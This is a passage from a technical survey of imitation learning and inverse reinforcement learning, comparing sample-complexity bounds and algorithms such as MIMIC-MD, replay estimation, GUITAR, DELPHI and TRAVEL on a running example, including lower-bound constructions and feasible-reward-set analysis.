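More labels reduce only the second part. But if mistakes are easy to undo, the first part leads to a much smaller loss than in cloning. With μ = 1 in the running example, an error rate of 2% leads to a loss of 1 point, whereas the cloning bound allows a loss of all 50.

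Keeping the regret low is harder than it sounds. A learner that refits to all its past labels can jump between policies that fit almost equally well, and make new mistakes after every jump. The algorithm MFTPL-P therefore trains an ensemble. Each member sees all the real labels plus a random number of fake examples, which are states with random actions attached. The noise makes the ensemble's average change gradually. For a class of B policies and μ-recoverability, the algorithm needs order

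μ²H²·√(|A|·log B/σ)/ε²

labels to bring the regret part below ε. The fake states come from a distribution that must cover everything the learner might visit, and no policy may visit any state more than 1/σ times as often as that distribution does. If it is uniform over the running example's 100 states, σ is 1/100 and the bound is about 590,000 labels, compared with 6,900 for STAGGER under realizability.

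A practical version, Bootstrap-DAgger, needs no covering distribution. It trains each ensemble member on a random resample of the real labels. Li and Zhang tested it on four simulated robots, with 50 new labels per round. With five members, it beat cloning and DAgger in every setting except one, where it tied with DAgger. The gaps were especially clear when the learner's network was too small to represent the expert's policy. Bootstrap-DAgger took about twice as long to run as DAgger.

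The improvement came from the states the ensemble selected for labeling. On two of the robots, a single policy trained on Bootstrap-DAgger's data did as well as the ensemble, while an ensemble trained on DAgger's data did no better than DAgger.

The remaining weakness is ν′, which, like RAIL's ε*, can be large because of bad early policies, even if the class contains a policy whose return is nearly as high as the expert's. Li and Zhang acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the training run and doesn't ensure that the learner finds the best policy in the class.

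### Advice that only the expert can follow

Gene Li's *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sketches a proof that no efficient algorithm can guarantee suboptimality within ε of that of the best policy in the class, even if the expert reports exact values for any state and action.

The environment is a tree in which every step goes left or right. One hidden path leads to a reward of 1. Every other path ends in one of 2^H final states, drawn at random, where one of two actions earns a reward of 1. The expert knows the correct action in every final state, so it can earn the reward by nearly any path. The learner's policies are fixed sequences of left and right turns. One of them follows the hidden path and earns the same reward as the expert, but the learner doesn't know which.

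The expert's values give almost no information about it. Until the end of the tree, going left and going right are both worth 1, because the expert would succeed either way. The learner has to try the sequences one by one or learn the correct action in a large share of the final states, so for a class of C policies it needs order C queries to the expert or to a generative model of the environment. With H = 50, C can be as large as 2⁴⁹, or about 6 × 10¹⁴. If a class of that size did contain the expert's policy, AggreVaTe's bound would be about 1.4 million episodes for a target of a quarter of a point.

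Li extends the result to experts that report only actions, since a learner could work out those actions from the values. The extension requires the expert to choose between left and right without favouring the hidden path, because otherwise a single demonstration would reveal that path.

OVI is consistent with this lower bound because a value class that covers all these environments has to include every possible pattern of correct actions in the final states, so log|𝒬| is of order 2^H.

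The underlying problem is that both labels and values are based on the expert's skill at every later step. A driver who can handle an icy mountain pass may truthfully say that the pass and the motorway are equally good. A learner that can't drive on ice needs to know which road it can handle, and it won't find out by asking the expert about more junctions.

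## Known dynamics, simulators and restarts in place of expert queries

A learner that can't drive on ice could find out which road suits it by trying both in a simulator, without asking the expert. Access to the environment can replace some of the expert's work in other tasks too. How much depends on whether the learner has the exact transition probabilities, a simulator that produces sample episodes, or a simulator that can also start an episode from a chosen state. In most of the work below, a deterministic expert records N trajectories and is then no longer available. The number of environment steps is a separate measure, which some of the theorems ignore.

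### Copying where possible and planning elsewhere

If the expert may use a separate policy at each step, behaviour cloning has a suboptimality of order |S|H²/N and needs 250,000 trajectories in the running example. In unfamiliar states, where a clone has to guess, a learner that knows the transition probabilities can work out where each action leads and plan accordingly. Rajaraman and colleagues built MIMIC-MD on this idea ("MD" stands for minimum distance):

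1. Split the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Copy the expert's action for every pair of a state and a step that appears in the first half. These pairs are "covered".
3. In the second half, find the trajectories that leave the covered pairs at some point. From that point on, record how often they visit each state and take each action at each step.
4. Among all policies that satisfy step 2, choose the one whose own frequencies after leaving come closest to the recorded ones. The learner can calculate these from the known dynamics.

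The second half is needed because a trajectory never leaves the pairs it contributed. Choosing the policy with the smallest logarithmic loss can't replace step 4, because all policies that copy the demonstrations give them the same probability, whatever those policies do in states outside the demonstrations.

An episode that stays within the covered pairs is equally likely under the learner and the expert, so only episodes that leave them can cause a loss. The probability that the expert has left the covered pairs by step t is at most about |S|t/N. A clone can lose that much expected reward at step t, which adds up to about |S|H²/N over the episode.

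MIMIC-MD's suboptimality comes only from the error in its estimated frequencies. If |S| outcomes have a total probability of p, the errors in estimating their probabilities from N samples add up to about √(|S|p/N). Setting p to |S|t/N gives |S|√t/N at step t, and summing over the H steps gives |S|H^(3/2)/N.

The full guarantee is the smaller of |S|H^(3/2)/N and H√(|S|/N). In the running example, MIMIC-MD needs about 35,000 trajectories, which is fewer than cloning needs by a factor of √H (about 7). The second bound is smaller only when N is below |S|H = 5,000, where the guaranteed loss is still above 7 points.

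Step 4 looked hard to compute at first because it involves polynomials of degree H. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) rewrites it as a convex problem that can be solved in polynomial time. The dynamics don't have to be exact either, since an error in solving step 4 is only added to the suboptimality. For stochastic experts, however, the 2020 paper has no better guarantee with known dynamics than cloning provides without them.

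### How much known dynamics can save

The same 2020 paper proves that every learner with known dynamics loses order |S|H/N in the worst case. The proof uses a process in which each episode stays in its starting state, so the learner has no need to plan. Rajaraman and colleagues later proved a lower bound of order H^(3/2)/N for processes with at least three states. With only two states, MIMIC-MD loses H·log H/N.

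The example that illustrates the proof has four states. An episode usually stays in a common state but at each step has a probability of about 1/N of moving to a fork. From there, one action leads to a final state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and the other leads to a final state that gives no reward. The expert's choice at the fork is an independent coin flip for each step of the episode. Since the learner never observes rewards, it can't simply head for the rewarding state.

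On average, N trajectories contain one visit to the fork at each step, and for about 37% of the steps they contain none. The learner knows exactly where both actions lead, but not what the expert chose at those unvisited steps, and these choices affect how often the expert ends up in the rewarding state. The resulting uncertainty at step t is of order √t/N, which adds up to H^(3/2)/N over the episode.

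This lower bound has no factor of |S|, so it shows that the power of H in MIMIC-MD's rate is right, but not that the whole rate is. In the running example, the two lower bounds give about 5,000 and 350 trajectories, while the guarantee requires 35,000.

The expert in the example is poor because it takes the worthless branch about half the time. If the learner can assume that the expert is optimal for the hidden reward, the loss in this process falls to order H·log(NH)/N. The learner pools all recorded visits to the fork, regardless of step, and takes each branch as often as the expert did. On average, this reproduces the expert's chance of reaching each final state almost exactly.

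The proportion may still be off in a particular data set. If the expert is mediocre, such errors can make the learner better or worse than the expert, so gains may offset large losses and keep the average loss small. No learner can do better than an optimal expert, so in that case the loss is never negative and a small average means that large losses are rare.

The MIMIC-MIXTURE algorithm extends this to any single target state in any process with known dynamics. It mixes the policy that reaches the state most often with the one that reaches it least, and the average visit probability is within order 1/N of the expert's, whatever the horizon. With three states, an optimal expert and a reward only at the last step, the suboptimality is then of order 1/N up to logarithmic factors. If the expert may be suboptimal, no algorithm can guarantee better than √H/N in that setting.

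The mixture works for only one target at a time. A policy that worked for all states at once would reduce the general bound to |S|H/N, but Rajaraman and colleagues leave open whether one exists. When the dynamics are unknown, assuming an optimal expert doesn't improve the worst case.

### Matching the expert's averages in a simulator

Learners more often have access to a simulator or the real environment than to exact transition probabilities. A common approach is moment matching, where a moment is the average of some function of states and actions, such as a car's speed or its distance from the centre of the lane. If the learner's averages equal the expert's for every function that could be the reward, the learner gets the same average reward as the expert.

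*Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman et al., 2022) describes this as a game in which an adversary looks for the function whose average differs most between the learner and the demonstrations, and the learner then changes its policy to reduce that difference. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) is a well-known method of this type.

In 2021, Swamy and others showed that the suboptimality of approximate moment matching grows only linearly in H if the learner can estimate the expert's averages to any accuracy. With N demonstrations, the bound is H√(|S|/N). For a target suboptimality of 1, moment matching then needs 250,000 trajectories, the same as cloning. For a target of 0.1, it needs 25 million, while cloning needs 2.5 million.

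A two-state process shows why moment matching can be slow. After the first step, the expert is equally likely to be in either state and stays there for the rest of the episode. Only one state gives reward. In 100 demonstrations, the unrewarding state might easily come up 55 times instead of 50. The expert took the same action in every demonstration, but the learner has to deviate from it to match that proportion, and loses about 2.5 points over a 50-step episode. Cloning avoids this loss because it copies the action and ignores the proportions.

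Cloning has the opposite weakness. Suppose the expert's action always leads to a random state in a large group, and the demonstrations miss a few of these states. A cloned policy has to guess when it reaches one of them, while a moment-matching learner can find out in the simulator that the expert's usual action leads back to states in the demonstrations.

### Replay estimation

Swamy and colleagues combine the two methods by using a clone to produce more data:

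1. Split the demonstrations in half and train a clone on the first half.
2. Score each state and step from 0 to 1 according to how reliably the clone reproduces the expert's action there. With a lookup table, the score is 1 for covered pairs and 0 for the rest.
3. Run the clone in the simulator many times. Weight each step by the product of the scores up to that point, so that an episode stops counting once the clone has entered unfamiliar territory.
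4. Estimate the expert's averages from these weighted runs, and use the second half of the demonstrations for the part that the weights leave out.
5. Match the learner's averages to the combined estimate.

In the two-state process, the clone can replay the expert's action thousands of times without further input from the expert, and the proportions settle near one half.

With lookup tables, replay estimation has the same rate as MIMIC-MD, up to logarithmic factors. For larger policy classes, Swamy and colleagues bound its loss by roughly the moment-matching bound times √(C/H), where C is the cloning bound. In the running example with 35,000 trajectories, the bounds on loss are 7 points for cloning, 2.7 for moment matching and 1 for replay estimation. The result for larger classes requires known dynamics, a clone whose parameters are close to the expert's, and few states in which the clone's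 top two actions have nearly equal scores.

The continuous-control experiments used disagreement among several clones to estimate the scores. Replay estimation improved on moment matching for simulated walking and hopping robots with noisy dynamics. When the robots instead started from perturbed positions, both methods did better than cloning.

The main theorem allows an unlimited number of simulator episodes. Xu, Li, Yu and Luo (2023) bound this number in *Provably Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with Unknown Transitions*. Their learner first explores the environment without a reward, estimates the transition probabilities, and then imitates the expert in the estimated model. It needs order |S|H^(3/2)/ε expert trajectories, as MIMIC-MD does, and order |S|²|A|H³/ε² episodes of its own.

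The table evaluates these guarantees for the running example, with an expert that may use a separate policy at each step.

| Method | Access to the environment | Expert trajectories | Learner's own episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | 250,000 | None |
| Moment matching | Simulator | 250,000 | Not counted |
| Replay estimation | Simulator | 35,000 | Unlimited |
| MIMIC-MD | Exact probabilities | 35,000 | None |
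| Exploration, then imitation | Unknown environment | 35,000 | 5 billion |

Exploring an unknown environment therefore saves about 215,000 expert trajectories but requires 5 billion episodes, or 250 billion steps. This may be worthwhile in a fast simulator but is infeasible on a physical robot.

### Restarting in the expert's states

The number of steps can be far larger when the environment has many states. In most moment-matching methods, the learner must solve a new reinforcement learning problem whenever the adversary changes the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) uses a tree-structured environment to show how many steps this can take.

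The tree branches into |A| actions at each of H steps, and the expert always takes the leftmost one. Each possible reward function gives 1 point at a single leaf and nothing elsewhere. When the adversary proposes such a reward, the learner may have to visit nearly all |A|^H leaves to find the one that gives the point. With 4 actions and 50 steps, there are about 10³⁰ leaves.

This lower bound applies to the standard algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning, not to imitation in general. Behavioral cloning would solve the tree with one demonstration, since the expert goes left at every step. The tree has exponentially many states, so the bound doesn't apply to the running example, which has only 100.

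Even so, most of the search is unnecessary. As *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) puts the problem, the learner competes with all policies, although it would be enough to compete with those that visit similar states to the expert's. Swamy and colleagues restrict the search by starting the learner's episodes in states from the demonstrations. Their algorithm MMDP (Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming) works backwards:

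1. Start episodes in states that the expert reached at the last step, try random actions, and choose a policy for that step by moment matching.
2. Start in the expert's states one step earlier, try random actions, and follow the policy already chosen for the last step. Use the results to choose a policy for the current step.
3. Continue in this way back to the first step.

In the tree, the learner always starts on the expert's path and compares only four actions at a time. It makes 50 such comparisons instead of searching 10³⁰ leaves.

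For each time step, MMDP needs order

H³|A|²·log(|Π||F|/δ)/ε̄²

environment steps, where F is the class of candidate rewards and ε̄ is the accuracy of the match. The growth in H is now polynomial, but the suboptimality can be as large as ε̄H². A target of 1 in the running example requires an ε̄ of 1/2,500. For a lookup table, that comes to about 10¹⁷ steps in total, even without the contribution from F. The analysis also takes the expert's state distribution as given, so it doesn't establish how many demonstrations are enough.

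The restarts cause the quadratic growth in error. On the cliff, a learner that errs only at the first step, with probability ε̄H, has an expected loss of ε̄H², the same as a clone. Only one in H restarts begins at that step, so the average training error is only ε̄. If training had begun from the ordinary starting state, the training error would have been ε̄H, and the loss only H times as large.

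Cloning can also have a quadratic loss, but MMDP can account for its later policies when it learns earlier ones. In another example, the states form three rows, the expert moves along the middle one, and the learner earns reward in the top two. If the learner's policy for the second step sometimes slips down a row, MMDP learns to move up at the first step, so a slip only takes it back to the middle. A clone copies the expert and stays in the middle, so it sometimes slips to the bottom row, where it earns no reward.

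A practical version, FILTER, mixes restarts with ordinary episodes. Its bound is the smaller of the quadratic bound and a linear bound, each with its own training error. Swamy and colleagues couldn't prove how small both errors become under a given mixture.

The FILTER experiments on simulated robots used 25 demonstrations. Cloning already matches the expert with that much data, so the learner's action was sometimes replaced with a random one to make the locomotion tasks harder. FILTER learned faster than ordinary moment matching in four of five environments. Equal numbers of restarts and ordinary starts worked best for locomotion, perhaps because the robot has to learn to accelerate before it can copy the expert's gait. In mazes, where exploration is the main difficulty, restarting every time worked better.

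Restarts require a simulator that can be set to any state. *The Virtues of Pessimism* tests a less demanding method that adds the expert's recorded steps to the learner's training data. With this addition, four simulated robots took between 0.7 and 1.5 million environment steps to reach 90% of the expert's performance, significantly fewer than without it.

### When the learner can't follow the expert

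Restarting in the expert's states makes less sense if the learner can't reach those states or continue from them as the expert would. A humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never learn to reach that point. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies such learners, whose policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy.

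They first consider known dynamics and unlimited computation. Their algorithm, STILE, computes the distribution of states and actions that each candidate policy would produce and picks the policy whose distribution is closest to the demonstrations. With discounted rewards and effective horizon H, the chosen policy's suboptimality is at most 3H times the smallest distance between any candidate's distribution and the expert's, plus a term of order H√(log|Π|/N). The distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, which is at most 2.

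The error due to the policy class therefore grows linearly in H, whereas the classical behavioral cloning bound is quadratic. But STILE has to compare every pair of candidates, which is impossible when the candidates are neural networks. The guarantee is also vacuous on the hidden-path tree in Li's lower bound, where the expert's state distribution is almost as far as possible from that of the policy the learner needs.

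For a practical algorithm, Espinosa-Dice and colleagues measure how well the policy class can improve on a given policy in the expert's states. They compare the average improvement from choosing the best action in each state separately with the most that a single policy from the class can achieve. The largest gap, over all starting policies and rewards, is the "policy completeness error" ε_Π. It can be small even if no policy in the class takes the expert's actions, because other actions may be nearly as good.

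Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between updating a reward and searching for a better policy with restarts. With unlimited expert data, its suboptimality after n rounds is at most

H·ε_Π + H²·ε_opt + H√(log|R|/n),

where ε_opt is the error of the policy search and R is the class of rewards. More computation reduces the last two terms but not the first.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues describe ε_Π as acceptable if it stays constant as H grows, since the first term then grows linearly, but the total reward also grows linearly. With ε_Π = 1 in the running example, the bound allows a loss of all 50 points, and a target loss of 1 requires an ε_Π below 1/50. They also acknowledge that their condition doesn't account for mistakes from which no policy can recover.

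The theory suggests restarting in states visited by the best policy the learner can carry out. That policy is unknown, but other data may cover similar states. A robot's own mediocre attempts at a task could be more useful for this purpose than a human's perfect ones. The analysis includes a coverage factor, which measures how much more often any state occurs under the best feasible policy than in the additional data. The data help more when this factor is smaller.

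In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the expert's route. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved it. Restarting in the expert's states didn't help, because many of them lay on a route the robot couldn't take. In another experiment, the learner's limbs had different lengths and joint ranges from the expert's, so the simulator couldn't place it in the expert's positions. Restarts from suitable states again made learning faster.

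The restart states in these main experiments came from the best policy available to the learner, which is what the learner is trying to find. The results therefore indicate how useful ideal restarts could be, but a real project would usually have worse data.

### Rewards, resets and a few questions

A learner can also combine exploration with a small number of expert labels. Amortila, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *A Few Expert Queries Suffices for Sample-Efficient RL with Resets and Linear Value Approximation*, consider a learner that observes rewards, unlike the imitators discussed so far. It can also return to the state it has just left and try another action. They assume that the expert's expected future reward from each state (its value) is a weighted sum of d known features, with weights the learner doesn't know.

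Their algorithm, DELPHI, makes a guess and tests it:

1. Among the weights that fit all the expert's answers so far, choose those that predict the highest reward from the starting state.
2. Run episodes. In each state, try every action repeatedly and look for one that is consistent with the guess, meaning that the predicted value of the state equals the immediate reward plus the average predicted value of the next state. Take that action.
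3. If no action is consistent, ask the expert what to do. The true weights must be consistent with the expert's action, so discard all weights that aren't, and return to step 1.
4. If many episodes pass without such a state, stop and keep the current policy.

When DELPHI stops, its predictions are accurate for its own policy. Its guess was also optimistic, so the reward it predicts for that policy is at least as high as the expert's. The policy must therefore do about as well as the expert, even if it behaves differently.

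Each answer from the expert adds a linear equation that the earlier answers didn't imply. If the learner could measure averages exactly, it would run out of new equations after at most d + 1 questions. With sampling errors, the number of labels is of order d·log(B/ε) regardless of H, where B limits the size of the weights.

In exchange, the learner needs on the order of d²H⁵|A|B⁴/ε⁴ environment steps, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose ten features describe the expert's values (d = 10) in a task with |A| = 4, H = 50 and ε = 1. If the expert can earn 50 points, B must be at least 50. With B = 50, the formulas give about 40 labels and 10¹⁸ steps.

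Without labels, some environments of this type require exponentially many steps. Amortila and colleagues prove that a learner limited to polynomially many steps needs at least order √d labels in the worst case, so the best possible number lies between order √d and order d. When only the expert's policy is assumed to be linear in the features, the lower bound rises to order d.

Rewards are a weak substitute for demonstrations in small environments too. Rajaraman and colleagues compare the best worst-case rates for the two kinds of data when the dynamics are unknown. In the running example, reinforcement learning without an expert takes on the order of 50 million episodes, while cloning takes 250,000 demonstrations.

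### What the environment can't reveal

The savings from known dynamics are largest when the expert uses a separate policy at each step. If it uses one policy throughout, cloning with the logarithmic loss needs only 6,900 trajectories in the running example, compared with 35,000 under MIMIC-MD's guarantee, which doesn't account for the shared policy.

Better use of the dynamics could lower the figure of 6,900, but not by much in the worst case. The two-state lower bound of Foster and colleagues holds even when the learner knows the dynamics exactly. The version with 99 rare states requires about 1,400 expert trajectories, however many episodes the learner simulates.

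Restarts alone don't help either, because the learner can place itself in a rare state but has nobody to copy there.

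## Recovering rewards when any state can be queried

A generative model returns a sampled next state and an expert action for any state and action. With this access, copying a deterministic expert takes only 100 labels in the running example, or 5,000 if the expert's policy changes from step to step. Theorists have mostly studied this kind of access for the harder problem of recovering the reward behind the expert's behaviour.

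Recovering the reward is worth the extra effort if the environment may change. *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a 3 × 3 grid with an obstacle in the middle cell, which bounces the learner back with probability p and otherwise lets it through. The best route goes through the middle when p is low and around it when p is close to 1. The expert acted in a grid with p = 80%. A policy cloned from the expert worked well there but got worse as p fell to 50%, 20% and 0 in the test grids. A learner that recovered a reward and planned with it in each new grid found an optimal policy.

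### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. An explicit formula for it follows from the definition of optimality. For a given reward r, let V_h(s) be the expected reward that the expert earns from state s at step h onwards, with V_{H+1} = 0. If the learner takes action a in s and the expert continues from the next state s′, the expected total is r_h(s, a) + E[V_{h+1}(s′)]. The expert is optimal if this total never exceeds V_h(s), and for the actions that the expert takes, the two are equal. For any other action, let A_h(s, a) ≥ 0 be the shortfall. Rearranging gives

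r_h(s, a) = −A_h(s, a)·1{the expert never takes a in s} + V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)],

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula also works in reverse. Any non-negative numbers A and any function V produce a reward that makes the expert optimal.

Suppose there are two states, Left and Right, two actions, "stay" and "switch", and H = 2. The expert switches in Left and stays in Right. One reward that fits this behaviour pays 1 for each step that begins in Right and nothing in Left. Then V₂ is 1 in Right and 0 in Left, V₁ is 2 in Right and 1 in Left, and a wrong action at the first step loses A₁ = 1. For switching in Left at the first step, the formula gives V₁(Left) − V₂(Right) = 0, as it should. (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, print a plus sign before the last term, which would give 2.)

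Setting V to 0 and A to 1 everywhere gives a very different reward, which is 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others. Setting both to 0 gives a reward of 0 everywhere. All three rewards make the expert's policy optimal, so no number of demonstrations in this environment can rule any of them out.

The two rewards lead to different behavior when the environment changes. If the two actions in Left swap effects, a learner that starts in Left and plans with the first reward chooses "stay", reaches Right and earns a point. A learner that plans with the penalty reward still chooses "switch", so it remains in Left and earns nothing under the first reward. The penalty reward only encodes the expert's policy, so it transfers no better than a cloned policy.

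### How estimation errors reach the reward

The learner doesn't know the dynamics or the expert's policy, so it estimates both and computes the feasible set from the estimates. Theorists measure the error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true feasible sets. This distance is at most ε if every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other that differs from it by at most ε for every state, action and step. The comparison has to run in both directions because a learner could otherwise match every reward in the true set by returning every possible reward.

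In this section ε is therefore usually an error in the reward, not the target suboptimality. Metelli and colleagues bounded it in 2021 by taking a truly feasible reward, keeping its A and V, and inserting the estimated dynamics and policy into the formula. In the notation for a fixed horizon, the reward for action a in state s changes by at most

A_h(s, a)·1{the learner is wrong about whether the expert takes a} + |E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − Ê[V_{h+1}(s′)]|,

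where Ê is the average under the estimated dynamics. The two sources of error simply add up.

With a deterministic expert, the first term disappears after one label per state. Shrinking the second takes far more data because V can be as large as the number of remaining steps. If the estimated probabilities of the next states are off by a total of 0.01 at the first of 50 steps, the reward there can be off by up to 0.49.

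The first term depends only on which actions the expert takes, because an optimal expert can mix only between equally good actions. Even rarely taken actions matter, and Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the number of labels must therefore grow as |S|/π_min, where π_min is the smallest nonzero probability with which the expert takes any action. Without a known minimum, no number of labels is enough. If π_min is 1%, their lower bound for 100 states and δ = 5% is about 7,500 labels.

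They also fill a gap in the earlier argument. The reward built from the estimates can fall outside the permitted range, here −1 to 1. In one of their examples, with H = 10, it reaches 9. Dividing the reward by 1 + e, where e is the largest error in the formula above, brings it back into range without changing which policies are optimal. The total error is then at most 2e/(1 + e).

### Uniform sampling and TRAVEL

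The 2021 paper separates a source environment, where the learner can query the generative model, from a target environment, whose dynamics the learner knows exactly. The expert is deterministic. Rewards are discounted, and H and H′ here are the effective horizons of the source and the target.

The simplest strategy samples every pair of a state and an action equally often until the widest confidence interval is narrow enough. To estimate the optimal action values in the target to within ε, it needs on the order of

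H²H′²|S||A|/ε²

samples. With H = H′ = 50 and ε = 1, the running example needs 2.5 billion. Only 100 of them contain new information about the expert, and the rest serve to estimate the dynamics. The suboptimality of the resulting policy can still be up to 2H′ times ε.

Lindner and colleagues adapted this strategy to episodes of fixed length. If the learner uses the recovered reward in the source environment, it needs on the order of H⁵|S||A|/ε² samples to bring the policy's suboptimality below ε, or about 125 billion for ε = 1. Copying the 100 labels would be better if the goal is only a policy for that environment.

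For the transfer guarantee, Metelli and colleagues assume that every reward feasible in the source environment is also feasible in the target, meaning that it fits the policy the expert would follow there. If rewards may depend on the action, this assumption can hold only when the expert would act the same way in both environments, because the penalty reward is always feasible in the source and makes the old policy the only optimal one in the target. In that case, a cloned policy would also transfer perfectly. The experiments use rewards that depend only on the state, which excludes such penalties.

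Observing the expert in several environments can also reduce the ambiguity. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a condition under which demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments yield a reward that transfers to any dynamics. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Villin, Freihaut and colleagues let the learner choose the environment for each round of demonstrations and prove that its loss across the available environments falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds.

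TRAVEL, short for Transferable Reward Active IRL, is the adaptive alternative to uniform sampling in the 2021 paper. It keeps one source environment but chooses which states and actions to sample there:

1. Estimate the feasible set from the samples so far, and let any inverse reinforcement learning algorithm pick one reward from it.
2. Find the policies that are close to optimal for that reward in the target environment.
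3. Calculate how to divide the next batch of samples so as to minimise the largest error that any of these policies could face. An uncertain reward counts for more if the policy often collects it.
4. Collect the batch, update the estimates, and repeat until the error bound falls below ε.

Let Δ(s, a) be how much worse action a is in the target than the best action in state s, measured under the truly feasible reward closest to the chosen one. TRAVEL samples each pair at most on the order of

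min{ H²H′²/ε², (ε_prev/ε)²·H²/Δ(s, a)² }

times, where ε_prev is the error bound one round before the end. If the last round halved the error bound, an action with Δ = 1 needs 10,000 samples in the example above, compared with 6.25 million under uniform sampling.

However, the best action in each state has Δ = 0 and gets no reduction, so in this bound TRAVEL can save at most a factor of |A|, which is 4 in the running example. If the chosen reward is nearly constant, all the gaps are close to zero and the bound guarantees no saving. Batch size also matters, because large batches make the allocation almost uniform and small ones require solving the optimisation problem many times.

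The gain in experiments was about the expected size. In a chain of 6 states with 10 actions, TRAVEL reached near-optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed, although uniform sampling seemed to do better at first. On randomly generated environments, three standard rules for choosing a reward, including maximum entropy, led to good policies faster than picking a feasible reward at random.

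### The lower bound and its matching sampler

Metelli and colleagues left open in 2021 whether their bound was tight. The 2023 paper answers a stricter version of the question, in which the learner has to recover the whole feasible set to within ε in Hausdorff distance. If the dynamics can differ between steps, every learner needs at least order

H³|S||A|·(log(1/δ) + |S|)/ε²

samples in the worst case, even if it already knows the expert's policy. If the dynamics are the same at every step, H³ becomes H².

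The proof uses an environment with one small irregularity. In nearly every state, each action leads to one of two final states with equal probability. In one unknown state, one unknown action makes the first final state more likely by a small amount q. The expert never takes that action, so its labels are the same wherever the irregularity is.

A feasible reward can be 1 per step in one final state and −1 in the other. The hidden action's value is then higher or lower than that of the expert's action by about 2qH, and the immediate rewards have to compensate for the difference. A learner that misses the irregularity gets the feasible set wrong by order qH. To keep the error below ε, it must detect a q of order ε/H, which takes order H²/ε² samples of that action. The learner has to search |S||A| state-action pairs, or H times as many possibilities if the irregularity can occur at just one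 step.

The extra factor of |S| comes from environments in which each action makes about half of the possible next states slightly more likely and the rest slightly less likely. The number of possible patterns is exponential in |S|, and for each pattern, some feasible rewards are sensitive to it. The 2021 bound doesn't have this factor because it concerns one reward at a time, and estimating the average of a single function V takes far fewer samples than estimating the whole distribution of next states.

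Uniform sampling matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithmic factors. The algorithm, US-IRL, repeatedly samples every combination of state, action and step once, updates its confidence intervals, and stops when they are all narrower than ε. If the dynamics are the same at every step, the formula gives 10 billion samples for the running example at a reward accuracy of 0.1. A policy that is optimal for a reward with error ε can lose up to 2Hε. With this bound, guaranteeing a suboptimality of at most 1 takes an accuracy of 0.01 and a trillion samples. It is unknown whether that many are necessary, because the lower bound concerns the reward, not the policy.

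In the worst case, choosing states adaptively reduces the number of samples needed here by at most constant and logarithmic factors. The Hausdorff distance depends on the largest error over all states and actions, so the learner can't neglect any of them, even those a good policy would rarely use. If the dynamics differ between steps, larger errors are acceptable at later steps, but exploiting this would reduce the total number of samples only by a factor of about three.

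The matching upper and lower bounds are still at least 20,000 times apart, because the upper bound has a constant factor of 8 and the lower bound has one of about 1/2,560. The detailed proof of the |S| factor also requires H to be at least 130. An adaptive learner could therefore do much better on a particular problem, but any guarantee would have to depend on features of that problem. TRAVEL's bound depends on the gaps Δ, which are defined only once the learner has chosen a reward. Metelli and colleagues leave open what should replace the gaps when the goal is to recover the entire feasible set.

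Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove an earlier lower bound for the easier goal of finding just one reward that makes a known policy optimal. Their environments have two actions and rewards that depend only on the state. They count the steps of a single long trajectory and show that order |S|·log|S| steps are necessary. With |S| = 100, their full formula gives only about 47 steps, fewer than one per state. In simulations with 7 states, all the methods they tested failed more than half the time near or below the bound, and improved only well above it.

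The factor of |S|² in US-IRL's bound is also a practical obstacle when states are camera images, because the number of possible images is enormous. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) pointed out in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that no existing algorithm for estimating the feasible set could scale to large state spaces.

### Restrictions that make the set unstable

Researchers often restrict the allowed rewards, partly to exclude uninformative ones such as the zero reward. Without such restrictions, a small error in the dynamics changes the feasible set only slightly. Metelli and colleagues show that under three common restrictions, a small error can change it substantially.

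The first is that the reward must depend only on the state. Suppose the expert's action leads to state X with probability 50.1% and otherwise to state Y, while the alternative action leads to each with probability 50%. The expert's choice then implies that the reward in X is at least as high as in Y. If the learner estimates 49.9% instead of 50.1%, it concludes the opposite. A reward of 1 in X and −1 in Y is feasible in the true environment, but the closest feasible reward under the estimate is 0 in both, so the distance between the sets is at least 1. Reducing the error doesn't help unless the learner correctly identifies which action is more likely to lead to X, which takes on the order of a million samples here. If the reward could depend on the action, a tiny adjustment to the immediate rewards would compensate for the error.

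This mistake hardly matters in the original environment, where the two actions are almost equally good. But after a transfer to an environment where one action always leads to X and the other always to Y, a learner with the wrong sign would choose Y and lose 2 points. State-only rewards exclude the penalties that prevent transfer, but they also allow a tiny estimation error to reverse the learner's preferences.

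The second restriction requires the reward to be the same at every step. In the two-step counterexample, the expert takes different actions in the same state at the first and last steps. The action it takes last must give at least as much immediate reward as the other. Taking the other action first can therefore be optimal only if it makes a better state more likely, and in the counterexample it does so only slightly. A learner that gets the direction of this small effect wrong has to conclude that this state is no better than the alternative. The distance between the feasible sets is then at least 1/4, however small the error.

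The third requires every wrong action to be worse than the expert's by at least a margin β. With H = 50, suppose the expert's action leads to a good final state 52% of the time and the alternative does 50% of the time. Immediate rewards can create a gap of at most 2 between the actions, and the difference of two percentage points can add almost another 2 over the remaining 49 steps, so a margin of 3.9 is possible. If the learner estimates 50% for both actions, the largest possible gap is 2, and no reward achieves that margin.

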